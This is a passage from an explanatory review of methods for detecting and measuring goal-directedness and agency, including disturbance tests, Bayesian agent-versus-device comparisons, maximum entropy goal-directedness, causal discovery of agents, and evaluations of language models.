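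To exclude cases like the ball, Nagel required the variables involved in the correction to be independent of each other. In a given bowl, the laws of mechanics determine the pull on the ball from its position, so the two cannot vary independently. A boiler, however, can run in a hot room if someone cuts the thermostat's wire, so the link between room temperature and the boiler's running depends on how this particular system works.

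Flint instead counts the ball as a weak optimizing system and measures strength by how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers would make the system stronger. *Defining optimization* lists cases like the ball under "boring optimization", because most definitions include them but people are usually interested in surprising or impressive optimization. An observer who follows Flint should therefore report which disturbances a system survived, since almost anything stable survives some.

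Kenton and colleagues complain that Flint's account does not say which part of an optimizing system is the agent. Flint replies that there may be no such part. Some trees regrow from a stump, but neither the leaves nor the roots direct the growth, and the DNA is in every cell and does nothing without the rest of the tree. When there is an agent, disturbing the system can help to find it. A robot moving a vase copes if someone shifts the vase but stops if someone cuts its wires. This is only a rule of thumb, because a well-built robot might have spare wires. The complaint matters in practice to market regulators, who may find that a high price keeps coming back but still need to know whose conduct to change. Kenton and colleagues' own method aims to identify the agent by changing what a system's actions do.

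### Patterns that repair themselves

Disturbance experiments work on systems that have no body in the usual sense. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2024) looked for self-maintaining patterns in Lenia, a relative of the Game of Life in which each cell has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being on or off. A pattern moves across the grid by growing at the front while it dies at the back. Hamon and colleagues added obstacles that destroy any part of a pattern that enters them. A pattern can detect an obstacle only through the damage to its own shape. Moving patterns found earlier by hand often died on contact.

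The search adjusted 132 numbers in Lenia's rules, along with the starting pattern. A program chose a target position slightly farther away than earlier patterns had reached, then adjusted the settings so that the pattern would be there after 50 steps. Later targets lay among randomly placed obstacles. Ten runs of the search produced 1,600 settings. In 486 of them, a single compact pattern formed, moved, and lasted much longer than the training period without vanishing or exploding. Hamon and colleagues then put each of these patterns through 50 trials of 2,000 steps with 24 obstacles, one of them directly in its path, and 261 of the patterns survived more than 95 percent of their trials.

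For comparison, Hamon and colleagues tried 117,000 random settings, which took about as many simulations as the whole search. They found only 30 moving patterns, 20 of which passed the obstacle test. The search was much better at finding moving patterns, but the random ones passed this test slightly more often (two-thirds of them did, compared with 54 percent of those from the search). The advantage of training was clearer in harder tests, where the best of the trained patterns moved faster among obstacles and were much more likely to survive moving obstacles. In a separate experiment, patterns trained without obstacles were less robust.

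The ten best patterns also withstood disturbances absent from their training, which is more informative than their survival among the kind of fixed obstacles they were trained on. They nearly always survived when only some of the cells updated at each step, and they kept working after most changes of scale, but fast-moving obstacles destroyed some of them. When Hamon and colleagues deleted part of a pattern by hand, the change of shape was enough to redirect it, without a central part controlling the turn.

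The survival score records whether a compact pattern still exists at the end, not whether it reached a particular place. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these patterns restore their own form, but weak evidence of any further goal. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (Biehl, 2018) makes a similar distinction. An observer has to identify a lasting entity before attributing a series of actions to it, and only then can the observer find a goal in those actions. A soap bubble is a lasting entity but not an agent. Identifying the entity can also be hard, especially in collisions. When two Lenia patterns collide, a third sometimes appears, and the observer has to decide which of the three, if any, are the originals.

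### Sorting arrays that seem to wait

Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, applied the recovery test to short programs that put numbers in order. They wanted a system so simple that no hidden mechanism could explain what it did. Usually one program moves all the numbers, but Zhang and colleagues made each number a "cell" that follows its own rule. In their version of bubble sort, for example, a cell swaps with its left neighbor if it is the smaller of the two, or with its right neighbor if it is the larger. They then "froze" up to three cells in each array so that they would not move on their own.

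The arrays sorted fairly well despite damage in the form of frozen cells. When other cells could still push the frozen ones aside, bubble sort left no cells out of order with one frozen cell and an average of 2.64 with three. When nothing could move the frozen cells, the averages were 1.91 and 5.37. The cell-based versions of all three sorting methods tested made fewer errors than the usual versions.

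Their more striking claim was that the arrays show *delayed gratification*, which means temporarily moving away from a goal to get closer later. They measured progress by "Sortedness", the share of cells that are larger than the cell to their left, with the first cell always counted as correct. To measure delayed gratification, they subtracted the size of a dip in Sortedness from the gain that followed, then divided the result by the size of the dip. Zhang and colleagues recognized that a random walk also moves backwards sometimes, so they checked whether frozen cells increased the effect. In bubble sort, the average rose from 0.24 with no frozen cells to 0.29, 0.32 and 0.37 with one, two and three. In insertion sort, which moves each number left into an already sorted section, it rose from 1.1 to 1.19. Selection sort, which repeatedly looks for the smallest remaining number, showed no clear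 trend. They concluded that the first two methods backtrack more when they meet frozen cells.

The backtracking may come from the measure. Sortedness compares only neighbors, so it can fall after a swap that brings the array closer to being in order. Another measure of progress is the number of pairs in the wrong order, whether or not they are neighbors. The table shows one array of four numbers, with no frozen cells, going through swaps that bubble sort allows.

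| Array | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3/4 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 2/4 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 3/4 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/4 | 0 |

The first swap correctly puts 1 ahead of 4, but Sortedness falls. The number of wrongly ordered pairs goes down by one at every step in any array, because swapping two neighbors changes only the order of those two numbers, and the cells in bubble sort and insertion sort swap with a neighbor only when the two are in the wrong order. Freezing some cells prevents certain swaps but never causes one that puts two numbers in the wrong order, so by this count neither method ever makes the array less sorted, even with frozen cells.

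The rise from 0.24 to 0.37 still shows that frozen cells change the path an array takes through its possible orders. But whether part of that path is a detour depends on how one measures distance from the goal, and two reasonable measures give different answers. The lower error counts are better evidence of robustness because they depend only on the final order.

### Where the goal is stored

The sorting cells and the room with the constant heater both reach a predictable end, even though no cell contains the instruction to sort the whole array and no part of the room records the number 20. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store information about a goal and keep it stable.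 *A Matter of Time* (2026) applies a similar idea to systems that seem to anticipate events. If disturbing the internal structure that supposedly does the anticipating has no specific effect on how the system adapts, beyond what external feedback explains, the system was not relying on anticipation.

To test a thermostat, the observer has to change the suspected goal by setting the dial to 18 degrees, and then wait for the weather to change. The first step alone is not enough, because turning the constant heater down from 2 kilowatts to 1.8 also brings its room to 18 degrees when it is freezing outside. When the weather changes, the thermostat will hold its room at 18, while the heater's room will drift away.

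## Whether assuming a goal improves prediction

A system's individual actions contain more information than the state it ends up in. If the system is pursuing a goal, assuming that goal should make its actions easier to predict. This is Dennett's intentional stance, and two groups of researchers have turned it into a calculation. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare predictions that assume a goal with predictions from simple reaction rules, while MacDermott and colleagues compare them with predictions that assume random choice.

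### Rules against goals

Orseau and colleagues describe the same system in two ways. As a *device*, it follows a rule that gives an output for each input, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". As an *agent*, it has a goal and usually does whatever best achieves it. "Agent" here is only a label for the description that includes a goal, so a system can count as an agent even if it doesn't choose its actions for their effects.

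The observer does not know which rule the device would follow, so the calculation includes all the candidates. Each rule *d* gets a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The observer then averages the probabilities that the rules give to what the system actually did:

M_device = Σ_d w_d · P(actions | inputs, d)

A weighted average like this is called a *mixture*. To build the one for agents, the observer works out the best action in every situation for each candidate goal *u*. Real systems make mistakes, so Orseau and colleagues assume that the agent picks a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. They average over every error rate from 0 to 1, and then over the goals:

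M_agent = Σ_u w_u · ∫ P(actions | inputs, u, ε) dε

Before seeing any actions, the observer considers the two descriptions equally likely. Bayes' rule then gives

P(agent | actions, inputs) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

The experiment uses a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device's rule may depend only on what is in the square ahead (six possibilities) and on the last move (four). That makes 24 situations and more than 10¹⁴ rules, not counting rules that involve chance. An agent's goal is to reach one of the balloons, and each balloon has a weight of one quarter.

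The device mixture starts with all four moves equally likely in every situation. If the triangle has turned right all *n* times it was in some situation, the mixture gives another right turn there a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4), which is 1/4 at first, then 2/5, then 1/2. So even a perfectly regular device is hard to predict until it has been observed several times in each situation. Now suppose the triangle makes 20 moves, each the single best move toward the red balloon. The agent mixture gives this path a probability of at least 1/4 × 1/21, or 1 in 84, whereas random choice would produce it about once in a trillion tries.

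Orseau and colleagues report the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better prediction. A difference of 1, called a *nat*, means one description makes the path about 2.7 times as probable as the other.

| Path of the triangle | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
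| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The device description makes the circling path nearly 300 million times as probable as the agent description does. For the straight run to the magenta balloon, the agent description is favored by a factor of only about 940, because a simple rule also predicts a fairly direct path quite well. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of a goal, favoring the agent description by a factor of nearly 100,000 even though the triangle wasted 30 steps. The blue balloon is hard to reach, and few reactive rules would lead there. The method can therefore detect an optimizer even when it is inefficient.

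The method can also allow for agents that switch goals. In one run the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. Assuming an agent with a single fixed goal predicted this path worse than assuming a device, with scores of 92.14 and 64.49 (lower is better). Orseau and colleagues then let the agent switch goals at step *t* with probability 1/(t + 1), which lowered its score to 30.30. An observer who had considered only fixed goals would have called the system a device.

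The experimenters supplied the triangle's moves themselves. The results show that the method sorts paths much as a person would, but not that it can find a goal in a system whose goals nobody knows.

### Why random moves came out as a device

The triangle that moved at random got a probability of 0.92 of being a device. The calculation assumes that every path comes from an agent or a device, so the two probabilities add up to 1 even when both descriptions are poor. The gap between them was only 2.47 nats, and much of it came from chance. The triangle happened to go right all four times that it had just moved up and had a wall ahead. The device mixture gives this streak a probability of 1 in 35, compared with 1 in 256 for random choice, an advantage of 2 nats.

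Assigning equal probability to each of the four moves gives a log loss of 1.39 nats per move, or about 139 for the whole path, which is lower than the loss under either description. If the observer added "moves at random" as a third possibility and gave all three equal weight at the start, the random option would end up with a probability of about 95 percent or more. So the 0.92 is not evidence that the triangle was following a rule.

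### Which rules and which goals

Unlike the grid, most real systems have no short list of goals or natural list of situations. For these systems, Orseau and colleagues suggest considering every possible computer program and giving a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so that shorter descriptions count for more. But one of those programs is a general planner, and a device can consist of that planner plus a goal. Any agent can therefore also be described as a device, and that description is longer only by the length of the planner. This limits how strong the evidence for agency can ever be.

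The observer could avoid this by also penalizing programs that take a long time to run, which lowers the weight of a device with a planner inside it. But if the planning done by agents is still not penalized, almost everything starts to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues propose compensating by lowering the weights of goals, for example to 2^(−2ℓ). They give no independent reason for that figure, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

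The choice matters little in clear cases. AlphaGo's policy network, which plays go without searching ahead, is far easier to describe as trying to win than by listing its weights. A thermostat is a less clear case, because "heat when it is cold" is about as short a description as "keep the room near the set temperature".

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, doubt that anyone can separate agents from devices in principle. They proved that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the single best policy for some combination of environment and goal. Even the triangle that runs in circles therefore fits some goal perfectly. The proof doesn't contradict the gridworld results, because Orseau and colleagues fixed the environment and allowed only four goals, but it means that their method depends on such restrictions to tell agents from devices.

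Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, had earlier applied Bayes' rule to patterns in cellular automata such as the Game of Life. He wanted a precise version of the ethical theory that tells us to satisfy as many preferences as possible, so he needed to say what any given pattern prefers:

P(goal | pattern) = P(pattern | goal) · P(goal) / P(pattern)

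P(pattern | goal) is the probability that a roughly rational agent with that goal would choose this pattern. If many other patterns would serve the goal equally well, the probability is split among them and each has a small share. This is why Oesterheld would not attribute a desire for disorder to everything that increases disorder. P(goal) is higher for goals with short descriptions, so goals tailored to fit the pattern get a lower probability.

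Nobody can compute the result, because it requires a sum over all possible utility functions, and Oesterheld left open exactly what a rational chooser would do. He also treated a pattern's goal as the goal of whoever might have chosen it. By that standard, a bottle cap's goal is to keep water in the bottle, the conclusion Filan rejected.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), which does not require a list of rival rules. In their setup, an observer knows only the utility function of the mouse in the corridor and how well the mouse does on average. To predict its behavior without assuming anything else, the observer picks the policy with the highest *entropy*, meaning the least predictable one, among all those that reach that average utility. Repeating this for every average utility the mouse could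 reach gives a family of policies that runs from random choice to perfect play.

For a single decision, these policies have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

Here *s* is what the mouse observes, *d* is its move, and E[U | d, s] is the utility it can expect from that move. β measures how rational the mouse is. At zero it moves at random, and as β grows it takes the best move more reliably. The formula also implies that mistakes are rarer when they lose more expected utility.

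MEG is the predictive advantage of the best-fitting member of this family over random choice:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π [ Σ_D ( ln π_β(D | observations) − ln(1/|D|) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, |D| is the number of options at each, and E_π is an average over what the system actually does.

If a mouse goes to the cheese with probability 0.8, and the utility is +1 for getting it and −1 for missing it, the best-fitting policy also goes to the cheese 80 percent of the time, which requires β = ln 2. The average log probability of this policy's predictions is 0.8 · ln 0.8 + 0.2 · ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random choice gives ln ½ = −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. If the mouse always gets the cheese, the best prediction has a log probability of 0, so MEG is 0.69 nats.

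These numbers measure evidence per episode. After 20 episodes with the 80 percent mouse, an observer can expect about 3.9 nats, or odds of roughly 47 to 1 in favor of the cheese hypothesis over random choice.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could instead give such a mouse a negative score. The unsigned score is convenient for detection because a system that reliably avoids an outcome is also steering. A mouse that turns toward the smell of cheese by reflex also scores 0.69, because MEG compares the goal only with chance. A high score therefore does not rule out a simple rule, and the device mixture is used to test for one.

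### What the theorems guarantee

Multiplying a utility function by a positive constant, or adding a constant to it, does not change what the mouse prefers, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that it does not change MEG either. It does change the results of an older technique that fixes β at 1. That technique predicts that the mouse will get the cheese 88 percent of the time, but 98 percent if the utilities double. A mouse that always gets the cheese would therefore seem more goal-directed under the doubled utilities, even though they describe the same preferences. MEG avoids this because the best-fitting β halves when the utilities double.

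They also prove that a system scores zero for any outcome it cannot affect. If nothing the mouse does can change the utility, every policy does equally well, and the least predictable policy is to choose at random. The "maximum entropy" model then predicts no better than the baseline.

Often the observer does not know the utility function. MEG is then the highest score that any function in a chosen set achieves. If the observer suspects only that the mouse cares about the cheese in some way, they effectively have three functions to try, in which the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or does not care about it. For larger problems, a neural network can represent the utility function, and the computer adjusts the network and β together to improve the prediction. This search may miss the best function, so its result is a lower bound on MEG.

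Another theorem implies that an observer can find evidence of a system's distant goal in how the system affects the near future. If a system can affect next week only through its effect on tomorrow, it is at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's, provided the observer allows every utility function over each state.

### Two experiments beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right corner. A cliff runs along the top row between them. Wind pushes the system up one extra square with probability 0.3. The system gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 in a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else.

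One experiment varied the error setting, which controls how often the system acts at random instead of following the best policy. MEG for the true reward was 2.4 nats at a setting of 0.1, 0.20 at 0.5 and almost zero at 0.9. With a utility function found by search instead of the true one, MEG was 26.1, 2.9 and 0.09 at the same settings.

The score of 2.4 is surprisingly low, because the best policy for the same reward scored 37.8. This is probably because the model assumes that serious mistakes are rare. The system in this experiment erred as often beside the cliff as anywhere else, so a model of a nearly rational agent that avoids the cliff predicted its behavior badly. The utility function that the computer found predicted the behavior about eleven times better than the true one, measured in nats. MEG can therefore give good evidence that a system is pursuing a goal but identify the wrong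 one.

The other experiment made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The system followed the best policy each time.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal grows, because more policies do well and success is weaker evidence of aiming at the goal. The score for the best reward found stays high because the best policy still heads for the nearest goal squares, and a reward for only those squares predicts its behavior better than the true reward does. In the row for one square, the reward found by the search scored slightly lower than the true reward. The search can therefore miss the best reward, so its result is only a lower bound.

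### Where MEG can mislead

An observer who doesn't know the system's policy can use a recording of its behavior in the formula instead. But the observer still has to know what a nearly rational agent would have done, which depends on the effects of actions the system may never have taken. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that observational data alone is not enough, and that the observer must be able to run other policies in the same environment. They also warn that the calculation may become infeasible when a system has very many possible states.

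The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer measures. Any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, because a utility function can be tailored to reward exactly those actions. Measuring how strongly a language model aims at the text it produces would therefore reveal very little. The usual remedy is to define the utility function over the effects of the system's actions and leave out the actions themselves. A low score does not show that a system lacks a goal, because the observer may have left out the outcome that matters. If the mouse cares about warmth and the observer records only cheese, the mouse may score near zero.

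MEG also depends on the situations in which the observer sees the system. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move sends one system into a room full of hard choices and the other into an empty corridor. A goal may also predict behavior well in the usual conditions and fail elsewhere, as in the maze with the red doors. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring MEG after interventions to separate such goals from real ones, but they left this for future work.

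### The cheese, the black hole and the second mouse

Rajcic and Søgaard raise several objections through variations on the mouse example. The theorem about outcomes that a system cannot affect explains why every policy scores zero in the maze without cheese. It also answers the objection about the stone, as they partly concede. But even a mouse that wrongly expects cheese and searches every corner of the empty maze scores zero. MEG uses the real effects of the mouse's moves, not what the mouse expects, so it can overlook a badly informed optimizer.

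They next replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They doubt that the theorem settles this case, because the mouse's moves lead to different places along the way. Strictly, the theorem covers only systems with no causal path to the outcome. But its proof requires only that every policy have the same expected utility. That is true here if only ending up in the hole counts, so the score is again zero. If the observer decides that the route matters too, the score can be positive, but for a different goal.

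The objection about how specifically to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece, any piece, any food, or the cheese for later. If all these goals lead to the same moves in the maze, they have the same MEG, and no theorem can distinguish them. When two goals predict different moves, MEG can rank them. In CliffWorld, for example, it was higher for the nearest squares than for the whole goal region. An experimenter can create such differences, for example by swapping the cheese for bread. The objection therefore limits what can be concluded about which goal a system has, but it is a much weaker objection to the claim that the system has a goal.

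The case of two mice is the most serious for markets and recommender systems. Each mouse responds to what it sees the other do, so the arrows in the causal model form a loop and the probabilities no longer separate into one factor per variable. Part of this problem comes from how Rajcic and Søgaard draw the model. If each mouse responds to the other's previous move, the loop becomes a chain through time, and an observer who knows the second mouse's policy can treat that mouse as part of the first one's environment.

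That does not help when the second mouse is also learning or bluffing. To work out what a rational first mouse would do, the observer then needs a theory of how the second would respond, which depends on what the second expects from the first. MEG's theorems do not cover such cases. Game theory has methods for them, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

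Rajcic and Søgaard propose watching how behavior develops in realistic simulations with many agents, without trying to assign goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends measures like MEG against the wider complaint that attributing a goal is only an interpretation. It argues that such measures make the interpretation explicit and tie it to stated candidate goals. This is a fair reply to the charge of vagueness, but it does not tell an observer which candidate goals to state.

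### From gridworlds to language models

Researchers changed the measure when they moved to larger systems. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, for example, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained a classifier on the internal activity of language models.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that MEG and similar measures confuse wanting something with being good at getting it. The mouse that finds the cheese 80 percent of the time may be trying as hard as it can with a poor sense of smell, or it may have an excellent nose and little interest in cheese. Everitt, who is also one of MEG's authors, and his colleagues compare a system's results with the best it could do given its abilities:

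GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

Researchers asked eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to complete tasks with blocks of unknown height. One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each measurement of a block was slightly wrong, and the instructions said that repeating measurements would help. To find out what a model could do, the researchers separately asked it only to estimate the height of a block, then simulated the towers it would have built with errors of that size. If random towers averaged 15 centimetres, the simulated ones 18 and the real ones 17, the model would have achieved two of the three centimetres the simulated towers gained over random ones, so its score would be two-thirds.

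Most of these models, which date from early 2025 or before, did not use their abilities fully. They often took too few measurements before building. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores. Encouraging prompts helped only a little. The measure separates effort from ability better than MEG does, but it works only for a goal that the experimenter has set and can break into smaller tasks, so it is of little use for finding an unknown goal.

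Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to walk to a goal square. The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental details of the layout.

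When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still reached the goal in 98.9 percent of runs, but it picked up the key in 17 percent of them, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key. An observer who recorded only arrivals at the goal square would have seen nearly perfect pursuit of that goal and missed the model's tendency to move toward the key. Arghal and colleagues conclude that behavior alone is not enough, and they also examined the model's internal activity.

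### What a recommender's logs leave out

Suppose a video app opens each evening with either a short clip or an episode of a serial. Users are more likely to click on the clip, but the episode makes them more likely to come back next week. An analyst with a year of logs suspects that the app is steering users toward return visits.

To apply either test, the analyst has to know which items the app could have shown, but logs usually record only those it did show. The number of options determines MEG's maximum, which is 0.69 nats per choice with two options and 9.2 with 10,000. The analyst also needs the information the app had about each user, because without it a choice that follows a strict rule may look random.

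The analyst has to define candidate goals by how users respond afterward, such as clicks tonight, visits next month or a change in what they like. A goal stated in terms of the recommendations themselves would fit any deterministic app. To find the best choice for each goal, the analyst must also know how users would have responded to items they were not shown. The logs can supply some of this information if the app shows randomly chosen items to a small share of users. Measuring effects that build up over months would require running a different policy on real users, or on a simulation of users that the analyst has reason to trust.

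The analyst must also list rival rules and weight them for the test that Orseau and colleagues propose. One obvious rule is to show whatever the user is most likely to click. On evenings when one item is better for both clicks and return visits, the rule and the goal predict the same choice, so the analyst can only tell them apart on evenings when their predictions differ.

Suppose there are 20 such evenings and the app shows the episode on 16. With the error rate that fits best, the goal of return visits makes these choices 47 times as probable as random choice does. Averaging over all error rates, as Orseau and colleagues do, reduces this to about 10 times, because the analyst no longer picks the error rate after seeing the data. Trying many goals and keeping the best would also inflate the result, so the analyst should choose the goal using some of the evenings and test it on the rest.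 A rule such as "show serials after nine o'clock" might still predict the 20 choices just as well, but neither calculation includes that rule unless the analyst adds it.

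## Whether the system adapts when its actions have new effects

Suppose the video app shows serials late in the evening. It may be following the rule "show serials after nine o'clock", or it may be choosing whatever brings users back. If serials stopped bringing users back, an app following the rule would keep showing them, while an app pursuing return visits would switch to something else, provided it could detect the change.

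Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Their definition includes the firm that adjusts its prices when its customers change, but not the rock that happens to fit the pipe.

They argue that this works better than asking how much a goal shortens the description of a system's behavior, as Orseau and colleagues do. The rock is exactly the right size to block the pipe, so a method that considers only what a system actually does might count the rock as an agent. And if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behavior is already too short for a goal to shorten. But even that system can change its choice when the effects of the choice change.

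### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues put a mouse in the middle of three squares. It moves left or right without knowing where the cheese is, and the floor is icy. The mouse lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that goes right can get the cheese by landing on the right when the cheese is there, or by slipping to the left when the cheese is there instead:

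P(cheese | go right) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

P(cheese | go left) = 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

An experimenter can now change where the cheese usually is, or change the ice so that it reverses most moves.

| Change | Mouse lands where it chose | Cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
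| Cheese moves | 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Ice reverses moves | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

After either change alone, a mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will switch to going left, while a mouse that goes right out of habit will not. If the experimenter makes both changes at once, going right is best again, so even a mouse that wants cheese and knows about both changes will keep going right.

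Reversing the ice is more revealing than moving the cheese. A mouse that heads for the place where it last found cheese would also switch direction when the cheese moves. But on the reversed ice it would keep heading right and usually end up on the left, without any cheese.

### From experiments to agents

In each trial the mouse makes a move (*D*), ends up in a position (*X*), and either gets the cheese or does not (*U*). Kenton and colleagues call these *object-level variables*. Each has a *mechanism variable*, the rule that determines it. The mechanism for *D* is the mouse's policy, the one for *X* is how slippery the ice is, and the one for *U* is where the cheese tends to be.

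Changing a variable differs from changing its mechanism partly in timing. If an experimenter changes the ice in every trial and waits for the mouse to settle into a new habit, that changes a mechanism. Lifting the mouse onto the left square in a single trial changes only an object-level variable, because the mouse has no chance to adapt.

The first of two algorithms turns the results of such experiments into a causal graph. For each ordered pair of variables, it holds all the others fixed, changes the first, and draws an arrow from the first to the second if the second responds. For the mouse, it draws arrows from the ice and the location of the cheese to the policy.

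But the mouse cares about the ice only because the ice affects its chance of cheese. To find this out, the experimenter can make the cheese independent of position, for example by feeding the mouse at random wherever it stands. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to the ice, so the arrow from the ice disappears. The arrow from the cheese has to pass two checks:

- It must remain when the experimenter cuts off any later effects of getting the cheese. In this model there are none to cut.
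- It must disappear when the mouse's move no longer affects where the mouse ends up.

Kenton and colleagues call an arrow that passes both checks *terminal*. The second algorithm labels the variable at the head of a terminal arrow as a decision and the variable at its tail as a utility, meaning something the agent values for its own sake. It assigns decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them. For the mouse, it finds one agent that chooses *D* for the sake of *U*.

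Unlike MEG, this procedure doesn't need a list of candidate goals, but the experimenter still has to choose the variables. If they left out the cheese and included only the move and the position, the algorithm would label the position as the utility.

### What the proof assumes

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms find the correct decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on the others in any way, and the agents must be able to learn of these changes. Agents must always respond optimally and break ties in a fixed order, so that they never switch policies without a reason. Each agent's decisions and utilities must be connected to each other and separate from those of other agents. Only the rules for decisions may adapt for the sake of later effects.

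That last assumption defines anything that adapts in this way as an agent. The proof therefore shows that the experiments identify adaptation correctly, but not that everything that adapts is an agent. Real systems rarely respond optimally. Under weaker conditions, the algorithms still find a decision if the model includes its goal or a step toward it, and if the experimenter's changes are large enough to alter the system's policy. But the algorithms may also report decisions where there are none.

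The second algorithm assumes that agents do not share a utility, so if a person and a robot both want only what the person wants, it counts them as one agent. It can also miss an agent whose behavior benefits it only through how someone else responds to it. Suppose Ann's favors directly help only Ben, but Ben is more generous to her because he knows she does them. Ann's choice has no direct effect on her own welfare, so the algorithm classifies it as chance. In actor-critic, a common training arrangement, the number of agents depends on how much detail the model includes.

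In the online discussion of the work, Kenton estimated that the effort required grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs grows at that rate, but the first algorithm may also have to try every setting of the other variables for each pair. Ten yes-or-no variables make 90 ordered pairs, and each pair has 256 settings of the other eight.

Another commenter, Ryan Carey, objected that an observer can't tell from a physical system which parts are policies. Tom Everitt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that repetition provides a natural way to separate mechanisms from object-level variables. In a game played many times, the events of one round are object-level variables, and the rules that carry over between rounds are mechanisms. Roman Leventov, in the discussion of Kenton and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that people can change their policy in response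 to a single event. The division therefore works well for a program that learns gradually from thousands of rounds, but less well for a trader who changes strategy after one phone call.

### The thermostat and its designer

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees when the weather changes, but it doesn't adapt when its actions have new effects. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room gets cold. The room then gets colder, and the heater stays on. A designer who had known about the rewiring would have built the thermostat to switch the heater on when the room got too warm. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

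They treat policies learned by *reinforcement learning* (training by trial, error and reward) in the same way. Once training ends, the policy usually stays fixed, so it does not adapt if its actions start to have new effects. Retraining in the changed environment would produce a different policy. The agent therefore includes the training process, and the finished policy alone is generally not an agent.

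Leventov found it counterintuitive to count a system and its history as one agent, because people think of agents as physical objects. Everitt defended the idea by extending it to biology. People would have different spinal reflexes if they had evolved under other conditions, so he traced a reflex back to a decision by evolution, just as a thermostat's agency comes from its designers. He also wanted a separate account of "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned, retrained or re-evolved.

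Including the creation process helps explain where a simple device's apparent purpose comes from. But it also makes a bottle cap part of an agent, since its designer would have changed its shape to fit a different bottle. Even the rock becomes part of an agent if a plumber picked it to fit the pipe. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer and its blueprint. If the model includes the blueprint, the blueprint is a decision and an accurate reading is the utility, but without the blueprint, the thermometer itself becomes the decision.

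An observer who wants to know what a system will do next should therefore also test the system without its creator. If someone reverses the heater tomorrow, the thermostat will keep cooling a cold room, however clever its designer was. Changing what a fixed policy's actions do may defeat it, but the process that made the policy may produce a replacement if it is still running. For example, a recommender that developers retrain every night may be unable to adapt during the day but adapt very well over a month.

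MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree in *Agency from a causal perspective*. They suggest measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it then performs, and how many kinds of change it can handle. They also use Dennett's distinction between creatures that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. These ways of adapting can differ greatly in speed, since a person who feels cold can quickly put on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow thicker fur.

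### A model that learns while its weights stay fixed

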